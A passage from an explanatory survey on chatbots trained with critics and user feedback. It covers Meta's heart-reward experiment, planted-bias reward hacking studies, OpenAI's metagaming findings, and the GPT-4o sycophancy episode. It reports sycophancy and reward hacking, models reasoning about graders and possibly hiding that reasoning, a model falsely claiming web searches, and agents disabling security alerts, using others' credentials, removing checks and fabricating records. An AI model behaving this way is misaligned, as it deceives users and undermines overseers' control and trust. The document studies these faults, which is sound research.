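| The user answers at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user answers with at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user answers joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

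Favouring messages that kept people talking raised the share of controversial replies to 24.5% without making the chatbot better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering once more. Favouring joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies to 8.5%, although it may also have made the chatbot less willing to discuss serious matters. The reported percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests that each is based on about 200 replies. If so, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, while the rise is of borderline statistical significance. The researchers only selected among BlenderBot's replies and never retrained it, so this was a fairly mild form of optimization.

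Meta optimized more strongly for user reactions in a later experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned real users to the versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

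| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased, but only by about 280 per million prompts at the highest weight. In the training data, people often gave a heart as they left a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned from this pattern to end conversations. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye several times in a row.

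A check before training would not have revealed the problem. Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those chatbots had trained on hearts, however. The reward model continued to predict hearts in the right direction afterwards, but the new chatbot had found a way to earn them that did not make its answers more useful. (The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so the 16% is an automatic estimate of the damage.)

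BlenderBot became more provocative when it was trained to get another message from the user, and Meta AI became more likely to try to end the conversation when it was trained to get a heart reaction. Neither change would help the man with the parking fine. He needs an answer that gets the deadline right, and he may well not react to it with a heart.

### Training on what users write

Users' written corrections contain more information than a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues used the method described above to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged each new reply by simulating how the user would rate it against ChatGPT's original reply.

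| Training of the Llama model | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% |
| New replies, written without seeing the old reply or the user's reaction | 46.3% |
| Replies rewritten in light of the user's reaction | 52.0% |
| Best of many replies, chosen by a general reward model | 47.9% |
| Best of many replies, chosen by a reward model that had a summary of the user's preferences | 51.3% |

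The second row helps to isolate the value of the users' corrections. Training on corrected replies raised the win rate by 19.5 points, while training on fresh replies made without the corrections raised it by 13.8. The corrections therefore added about 6 points, which seems worthwhile but is much less than the full 19.5.

The corrections also had to be filtered, because users sometimes give harmful advice, contradict their own earlier requests or object to a good reply. When the researchers trained on every rewrite, the model gained only 2.5 points on the users' conversations, compared with 23.4 when a reward model first removed the poor rewrites. A method that learns from users thus still depends heavily on an automatic judge of quality. Training on data from 1,268 users also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

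In a separate test, ten participants each rated 50 replies without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the two user-trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, which supports the claim that the training as a whole worked. The participants did not compare either model with the version that ignored users' reactions, so the evidence that the corrections themselves helped comes only from o3.

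### Critics in longer dialogues

The 2026 experiments that train on multi-turn dialogues mostly cover narrower tasks than general chat, such as emotional support or the maths tutoring and document editing described earlier. *FACES* (2026) trains a model for emotional support in conversations that include images. During training, a language model scores each reply on how well it shows an understanding of the person's situation, the kind of support it offers and its likely outcome. The language model scores each reply using three versions of the prompt, and the average score becomes part of the reward.

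In *FACES*, the training critic can consult reference notes on the situation, the strategy and the response, while the judges in the final test see only the conversation, the images and the finished replies. A reply can therefore do well in the test without resembling the reference answer. This is a sensible way to avoid grading the model against the same references used in its training, although the judges may still favor the same kinds of replies as the training critic.

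*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) also uses a critic's scores as rewards on multi-turn dialogues, but it trains the model to write the human's next message. It compares this method with training the model to assign a high probability to what the person actually wrote. A good simulator could stand in for users in later experiments. The missing experiment for chatbots is a randomised trial in which one version learns from a critic's verdicts on whole conversations, another learns from human labels, and real users talk to both.

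### When the score rises and quality does not

The repeated goodbyes and the comforting phrases are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a critic's score as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

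Here $J$ is the score for reply $y$ to conversation $x$, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's actual quality, $B$ is the part of the score that comes from the critic's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors mostly cancel over many replies, so training can raise the average score only through quality or bias. Early in training, improving the answers may be the easiest way to raise the score. Later, when further improvement is difficult, exploiting the bias may be easier. Reward hacking begins when the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

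Nobody can observe the two parts of an ordinary critic's score separately, so the researchers built a critic with a known bias. One copy of a language model scored each reply against a rubric, which gave the "clean" score. A second copy looked for a particular trick, such as the reply praising itself, and added 0.5 to the score if it found one. A self-praising answer with a clean score of 0.3 therefore receives 0.8 and beats an answer without self-praise whose clean score is 0.6.

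They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two kinds of task with four different biases. In six of the eight runs the model learned the trick. The score used in training continued to climb while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because the trick was rare in that kind of task. The models trained on health questions then took HealthBench, a test of medical answers:

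| Training on health questions | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42.8 |
| Critic without an added bias | 47.4 |
| Critic that rewards certain words | 44.4 |
| Critic that rewards blessings and good wishes | 43.2 |
| Critic that rewards self-praise | 36.1 |

Rewarding self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. The two middle results are more worrying in practice because the model still improved slightly. A developer who compared it only with the untrained version would conclude that the critic had worked, without knowing that most of the possible gain was lost.

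The timing also varied widely. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the word bias at about training step 116 and the self-praise bias at about step 478, so a test run that stopped at step 400 would have missed the second. Wang and colleagues found that a model discovers a trick sooner when the trick already tends to occur in good answers. In five of the six runs, the trick's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of its onset.

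A second automatic test may not reveal the damage. Some of the spoiled models' scores fell very little on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The researchers suspect that this model also gives higher scores to answers that use the same tricks.

The researchers planted these biases themselves, and natural ones are probably weaker and more mixed. The clean score also comes from a model, as in most experiments on reward hacking, because having people rate a chatbot at every stage of training would be expensive. Such experiments therefore give strong evidence that a chatbot can learn to raise one judge's score while lowering another's, but weaker evidence about how quickly people's ratings would fall.

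*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary critics with critics that reason at length before scoring. Chatbots trained with ordinary critics earned rising scores from those critics, but their scores from a stronger "gold-standard" model later fell. Chatbots trained with reasoning critics earned very high scores from both their critics and the stronger model. Reasoning critics may be harder to exploit, or the chatbots may have found answers that score well with both models without being better. Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between these explanations.

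### Models that reason about their graders

Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a model can learn to exploit a grader without any awareness that one exists. Some newer models also write about grading in their private reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, while training on difficult tasks, increasingly speculated about how the task would be scored and whether anyone was checking. OpenAI has seen the same tendency in more recent models. The rewards in that training did not come from a conversation critic, so this is only indirect evidence about chatbots trained on a critic's verdicts.

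Reasoning about graders accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In many of OpenAI's test scenarios, the rate of misconduct rose or stayed similarly high during this phase of training. A model might behave well because it expects a check, and behave differently when it expects none. Later safety training almost eliminated the reasoning in one scenario but increased it in another. Where it almost disappeared, OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing those thoughts down. Penalising the written thoughts could teach the model to hide them.

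This gives some reason to review production conversations as well as staged tests, since the model has less cause to treat production conversations as tests. Reviewers confirmed this kind of reasoning in about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT's production traffic. That figure excludes any such reasoning the model did not write down.

### Remedies for over-optimization

The simplest remedy is to give the doubtful reward less weight. When Han and colleagues reduced the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss in helpfulness shrank from 16% to 4%, and the chatbot kept about a third of the extra hearts. It didn't repeat its farewells, but it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the version trained without that reward. For future work, they suggest counting hearts only if the reply also scores well for helpfulness. This would probably stop a chatbot from saying goodbye to someone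 who has just asked a question.

Using several critics should help if their biases differ. Suppose one of three critics adds 0.5 for self-praise and the other two add nothing. Averaging their scores reduces the bonus to about 0.17, and taking the lowest score normally removes it. Neither method helps if all three reward self-praise. Three copies of the same model with different prompts are more likely to share a bias, so they are a weaker safeguard than three models from different developers. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combining critics as a common remedy, along with omitting a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the criteria vary. The paper itself proposes finding and repairing faults in the rubric before training starts.

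Bai and colleagues tried some of these ideas early. As with the revisions, they picked a principle at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. They also rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions. When the critic reasoned before choosing, it was nearly always certain, so they limited its stated confidence to between 40 and 60%. Without that limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme replies. They report these improvements mainly from their impressions of the replies and give no separate figures for each change.

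Scores from a critic or reward model also become less reliable as the chatbot changes, because it starts to write replies unlike any in the scoring model's training data. People can label a sample of the new replies, and the developer can then update the critic before training continues. Bai and colleagues had found such updates valuable in earlier work with human feedback, and proposed automating them with feedback from a model. Automatic updates would keep the critic up to date with the chatbot's current style. But if the critic gives self-praise high scores, its own labels will only repeat that preference, so at least some of the new labels have to come from people.

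### From one training run to months of use

These experiments can establish cause and effect. Meta's users did not choose their version of the chatbot, and the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so that weight almost certainly caused the extra goodbyes. The planted biases support a similarly firm conclusion about self-praise. Someone who only compared successive releases of a commercial chatbot could not separate the effect of the critic from that of new data or a larger model.

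Effects on people over months are much harder to establish this way. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often. The live test counted reactions to individual replies, so it does not show whether the more cheerful chatbot kept its users longer or gave them better advice.

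Users may also change their behaviour in response to the training. Jin, Xu and colleagues expect people to correct a chatbot more often if they know it learns from their corrections. Other users might give up on a chatbot that repeatedly says goodbye, and their conversations would be missing from the next round of training data. An experiment on a fixed set of old conversations cannot be used to measure either effect.

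## Searching real conversations for unknown faults

A rubric covers only the faults its writers have thought of. Before Meta's chatbot started saying goodbye too often, nobody would have written a criterion against it, and a critic working through a list would have had no reason to object to a polite farewell. To find an unlisted fault, a developer needs some other sign that a conversation went wrong, such as the user's mood, which Sheahan used.

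### From a worsening mood to a named fault

The search at OpenAI had four steps:

1. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The model considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change.
3. It explains what went wrong and how this affected the user, and quotes the conversation as evidence.
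4. Models group the diagnoses from many conversations and summarise each group.

In step 2, the critic should find ChatGPT not at fault if, for example, a man describes chest pain, ChatGPT correctly tells him to call an ambulance, and he is more frightened afterwards.

The critic's quotations make its work easier to check, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the conversation. This would catch invented quotations, but somebody still has to decide whether the real ones support the diagnosis.

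Grouping the diagnoses helps a developer find and act on faults that recur across conversations. One diagnosis might be about a report the chatbot promised for five o'clock, and another about a video that ChatGPT claimed to be rendering. In both cases the chatbot pretends to work between messages, so the developer can write a criterion for that fault and count how often it occurs. But grouping can also hide a rare fault, since three odd cases may end up in a large group with a label like "wrong information".

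Sheahan published seven cases. In one that resembles the parking fine, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently gave the magnitude and location of a much weaker earthquake elsewhere. The user questioned this several times, but ChatGPT kept repeating its answer and added that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. ChatGPT was relying on out-of-date sources. The critic detected that the user's account contradicted them and faulted ChatGPT for not admitting uncertainty or asking about the time and place. A critic that saw only the first answer, with its citations, might well have approved it.

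Another user wanted prompts that would get past an outside service's content filter, which did not break OpenAI's own rules for users. ChatGPT repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would work, but they kept failing. It also suggested ways around the service's policy and later retracted them. The critic objected to these suggestions. It also objected to the guarantees, because ChatGPT had no control over the filter and was wasting the user's time. A rubric written for this kind of conversation would probably have asked only whether ChatGPT should have helped.

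The cases differ in how much the critic had to infer. The user of the Excel macro described the damage, so the critic only had to judge what ChatGPT should have done instead. It concluded that ChatGPT should have asked or chosen a less destructive option. The user waiting for the promised background work knew only that nothing had arrived, so the critic had to compare ChatGPT's progress reports with one another.

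### What "twice as likely" means

Sheahan reports that conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain Model Spec violations. This supports using mood as a clue, but the post doesn't give the share of conversations in which the mood worsened or the share that contained violations.

Suppose that the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 1,000 conversations then contain 20 violations and the other 9,000 contain 90. A search that starts from mood would miss 82% of the violations even if the critic made no mistakes. More generally, if the mood worsens in a share $q$ of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, their share of all conversations with violations is

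$$\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

This reaches one half only when $q$ is a third, so if fewer than a third of ChatGPT's conversations leave people in a worse mood, most violations occur outside the conversations this search covers.

The saving in reading is also modest. On the same assumptions, a reviewer has to read 50 conversations with a worsening mood to find one violation, compared with 100 other conversations. That saving alone would hardly justify the extra step. The better reason to start with displeased users is that they often explain what went wrong, or at least give the critic something to explain.

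That same advantage may have inflated the ratio. When a user reports that a macro lost their data, the violation is easy to see, but the same macro looks harmless if the user never comes back. If whoever counted the violations read the whole conversation, they probably missed more of them where nobody complained, and the true difference could be smaller than twofold. A developer could test this by having experts examine a random sample from both groups, with the users' reactions removed, and check factual claims against outside sources.

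### Replies that please and harm

Searching for displeased users tends to miss bad replies that please people. The man who asked whether to stop speaking to his sister would probably have liked the warm, supportive reply, even if it hurt his family. Sycophancy often pleases users in this way, so developers usually measure it with critics that look for it specifically. Deception can also go unnoticed when the answer is right, because the user has no reason to complain. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web, a habit that OpenAI's researchers call "calculator hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

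Sheahan says that some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users. But the critic found those only because something in the conversation had already suggested that the user's mood was worsening, and that signal was sometimes only accidentally connected to the fault. In the gift-card case, the user was asking ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly intense pleas for money. The critic attributed the distress in those pleas to the user, and Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". The critic might have missed a scammer whose messages were calmer.

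The search found the conversation about making a girl cry for a similar reason. The user had come to depend on getting a response from the girl, and so grew anxious. If ChatGPT's tactics had worked, the user might have been delighted, and the search would have missed the conversation even though the harm was greater. Anyone outside the conversation has this problem, because the girl's mood appears in the text only if the user reports it.

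A developer can partly make up for this by having the critic read some conversations regardless of the user's mood. It would also make sense to check conversations in which the user becomes unusually enthusiastic, since flattery could be the cause. But the critic would have less evidence to work from there, because the user doesn't object.

### The test against expert labels

Sheahan also tested how well different models work as critics. The test set combined production conversations with ones in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The replies, written by GPT-4o and GPT-5, included both harmless and problematic ones, and problems were more common than in ordinary use. Human experts labelled the severity of the faults, and each critic scored every fault it detected from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe).

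The test measured two things. One was *calibration*, which here means how closely the critic's severity scores matched the experts' labels. A critic that gives the Excel macro a 6 and the repeated offers of help a 5 would be badly calibrated if experts gave them a 4 and a 1. The other was the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really have the fault) and recall (the share of conversations with the fault that the critic flags):

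$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A critic that flags every conversation has perfect recall, but if one conversation in ten is faulty, its precision is 10% and its F1 score is 0.18.

GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures, and o3 did better than o1. Higher reasoning effort also improved calibration, though less than the choice of model did. The post shows the calibration results and F1 scores only in charts, and its text gives the order but no exact values. It also doesn't state how many conversations the experts labelled or how often they agreed with one another.

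Sheahan attributes the higher F1 scores to better recall, so the stronger models mainly missed fewer faults. The scores are less informative about false alarms, which matter more in production than in the test because faults are rarer in production. A critic that finds 80% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would raise more false alarms than correct flags if fewer than about 6% of conversations were faulty.

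| | Test set, half of it faulty | Production, 1% faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty conversations in 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Faulty conversations flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Sound conversations flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94% | 14% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.24 |

These numbers are invented, but any test set with extra faults has this effect. In production the scores would be different, though the ranking of the models may well stay the same.

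More reasoning may not always help. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) concludes that reasoning improves a model's overall accuracy at detecting unsafe content and hallucinations but can reduce recall at critical operating points. An operating point is the strictness the developer chooses, such as allowing one false alarm per thousand conversations. In the paper's safety tests, models labeled single prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Diagnosing a long conversation is harder, so the result may not carry over. The finding still suggests comparing critics at the strictness the developer intends to use.

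Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit, and expects critics to keep improving as models do. Three models from one company are few to extrapolate from, but the trend is plausible. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, so current critics are probably better than those in the charts.

### Whether the search recovers known differences

Sheahan could also use the grouped diagnoses to check the critics. OpenAI already knew from users' posts on social media and its own release notes how some of its models differed. If the critics found the same differences using only the text of conversations, that would suggest they were detecting real differences.

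Tone problems were more prominent among the faults the critics found in GPT-5 than among those they found in GPT-4o, which had a more colloquial style. This matched complaints that GPT-5 seemed less warm. GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and was better at handling requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. Sheahan reports that the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

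The result about tone is hard to interpret because it describes tone's share of all faults rather than how often lapses of tone occur. Suppose GPT-4o produced 20 untrue statements and 10 lapses of tone per 1,000 conversations, and GPT-5 produced 10 of each. Tone would rise from a third of all faults to half, although GPT-5 was no colder. The public complaints suggest that tone did change as well, but the diagnoses alone can't show by how much.

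The models' users may also have differed. Someone who missed GPT-4o might have been irritable with GPT-5 from the first message. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists changes in users, tasks and settings among the things that complicate comparing models in real use. Having different models answer the same messages avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply.

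Recovering known differences is a good test of whether the critics work at all, but a weaker test of whether they can find unknown faults, because well-known faults tend to be common and to draw complaints from the people affected. A harder test would be to hide a known but rare fault in a large set of conversations and check whether it shows up as a separate group.

OpenAI ran this study on its own product, using conversations that only it holds. Sheahan had to translate, paraphrase and redact the published cases, which protects the users but prevents readers from checking the diagnoses. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. Several are unflattering, but outsiders can't tell whether worse ones were left out. Researchers elsewhere could try the same steps on WildChat or on donated histories, but they would have far fewer conversations to search, and most WildChat conversations end before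 the user has reacted to a reply.

### LASER and the cost of reading

Having a reasoning model read conversations is expensive. OpenAI has published a method for choosing what the model should read, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI says it combines logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for evaluating safety.

The parts in the name are standard tools. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A *logistic classifier* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

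$$p = \sigma(w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + \dots + w_ne_n + b)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the numbers in the conversation's embedding, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the formula for direct preference optimization. The classifier learns the weights and the constant from examples. Once the embeddings exist, it can score millions of conversations with almost no compute.

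"Recursively" suggests that the two models take turns. Typically in such a loop, the reasoning model labels a small first sample, and the classifier learns from those labels which embeddings tend to go with a fault. The classifier then scores all the conversations, the reasoning model labels the highest-scoring ones, and these new labels improve the classifier for the next round.

Using the classifier to choose conversations could save a lot of reading. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a certain fault and the developer can have the reasoning model read only 10,000. A random sample of that size would contain one of the 100 on average. If the classifier places 60 of them among its 10,000 highest scores, the reasoning model reads all 60.

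The remaining 40 will tend to be the ones least like the examples found so far, which is a problem when searching for unknown faults. If the first examples all come from angry users, the classifier may learn to recognise anger, and each round will then add more angry conversations. Developers can guard against this by reserving part of the reading for random conversations. If they read 2,000 of these per round, they would expect to see a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations about twice per round, but the fault in the example, which occurs once in 10,000, only about once in five rounds.

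A sample chosen this way also exaggerates how common a fault is. In the example, 60 of the 10,000 conversations have the fault, or 0.6%, while the true rate is 0.01%. To correct for this, the developer can give every conversation some chance of selection, record that chance, and weight each result by its inverse, so that a conversation with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. The same correction applies when the sample goes to human annotators.

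### Faults that ordinary use does not reveal

No sampling method can find a fault that hasn't occurred yet. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take long observation to detect, that its automatic monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. These points concern monitoring in training and internal use, but they apply to stored conversations too.

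Giving users what they asked for can lead to a fault. In one internal case, a user told an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A user who wanted fewer messages might well have been satisfied.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents to look for faults outside ordinary use. An auditor gives a model a task, watches what it does, and changes the task or its surroundings to try to provoke worse behavior. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the auditor keeps adjusting the situation until something goes wrong, its findings show what a model can do but give little idea of how often the model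 does it. When an audit exposes a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI's researchers confirm the finding and build a fixed test for it, which they can run on other models.

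## Measuring known faults in real conversations and training against them

OpenAI and Anthropic have described counting how often a known fault occurred in real conversations, training a chatbot to avoid it, and then counting again. In the earliest case, OpenAI had discussed the fault internally but had not measured it before a release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, finishing the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the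 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The feedback from the buttons probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

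Each change had looked beneficial on its own. For example, suppose honest criticism of a user's novel earns 0.2 more reward than flattery, and each of two changes gives flattery a bonus of 0.12. Honest criticism still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but with both, flattery leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. Han and colleagues' controlled experiment with hearts makes the explanation more plausible.

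The update also went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures could not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | Testers did not name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

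The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trial also measured thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI had just trained the model on, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Among the checks, only the expert testers' feedback was unfavorable. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

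Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for whether the model followed that section. It promised to add one, to let behavioural faults block a release even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help in the parking case, where the man discovers the mistake within two weeks, but less with someone who goes on enjoying the flattery.

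According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of production data, then used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

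The live figures are more convincing than the fixed test because they come from a random sample of replies to real users, and the two agree fairly well. But OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced both the reward and these measurements. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may explain only part of the improvement. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tried to make less sycophantic, so the improvement over the withdrawn version was probably larger.

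### Distress, delusion and dependence

OpenAI next worked on conversations in which the user may be in danger. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and to unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company mapped out the possible harms, measured them, had outside experts review its definitions, retrained the model and changed the product, then measured again.

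The definitions were *taxonomies*, detailed guides to what such conversations look like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. They serve as rubrics, and OpenAI used them both to train the model and to track its performance. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The desirable reply takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. A reply that accepted the story would be undesirable, even if it sounded kind.

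OpenAI estimated how common these situations were among ChatGPT's users:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% is about a million people. The three groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. In the row on suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably because these conversations are rare.

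These numbers describe the users' condition. To measure how well ChatGPT replied to these users, OpenAI used automated graders, estimates from production traffic, and psychiatrists' and psychologists' ratings of more than 1,800 replies.

| Measure | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant replies in automated tests, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
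| The same, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies that these scores imply | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in production traffic since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The two mental health results can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. The automated test suggests that October's update to GPT-5 cut bad replies by nearly 90% compared with the August version, while the clinicians' ratings suggest that the updated model gave about 40% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. To reconcile the results, one would have to know how the clinicians would have rated the August version.

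Suppose the clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's replies. A 39% reduction leaves about 24% for the October model. If they would have objected to 60% of the August model's replies, the update cut bad replies by 59%, but if they would have objected to 30%, it cut them by only 19%. The published 39% is compatible with either. We also can't safely assume that the August model was better than GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fast model did worse than GPT-4o on several kinds of disallowed content in the company's own tests at GPT-5's launch.

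The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. As an extreme example, suppose two equally good models each fail in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give it 0% and the other 90%. OpenAI's selection was milder, since the August model still passed 27% of the mental health cases. The production estimates avoid this problem, and they show smaller falls in failure rates than the automated tests do for mental health and emotional reliance. For self-harm, the production figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

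The clinicians' ratings are valuable because they don't depend on an automated grader, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Members of their network had also written ideal replies and advised OpenAI on its approach, so some raters may have helped set the standard they applied. The published percentages also don't show how many replies the clinicians still found undesirable.

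Testing unrelated abilities can reveal side effects of this kind of training. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% between August and October, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The change is small and may not be caused by the training on distress, but a developer who measured only the targeted fault would have missed it.

### Advice about people's own lives

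Few users are in a crisis of that kind, but many ask for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then selected the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they were attracted to. It excluded requests for facts or for opinions in general.

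An automatic grader judged these conversations for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Anthropic chose to train against sycophancy in relationship advice because it affected more conversations. Relationships accounted for 12% of the sample, or about 4,500 conversations. A quarter of those, about 1,100, were sycophantic, which is a third of all sycophantic conversations in the sample.

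In two common patterns, Claude agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked. As with the man who asked about his sister, a critic can check whether Claude stated the other person's motives as fact.

Anthropic looked for the cause of the sycophancy in how users reacted. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Anthropic attributes this to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, which it says makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when someone objects and it has heard only one side.

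Pushback alone can explain very little of the difference between domains, however. If the rates of 18% and 9% applied everywhere, relationship conversations would have a sycophancy rate of 10.9% and the others 10.4%. The actual rate for relationships was 25%, so most of the excess must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories themselves or a stronger effect of pushback on this subject. (The same calculation gives an overall rate of about 10%, slightly more than the 9% that Anthropic reports, so the figures may come from slightly different sets of conversations.)

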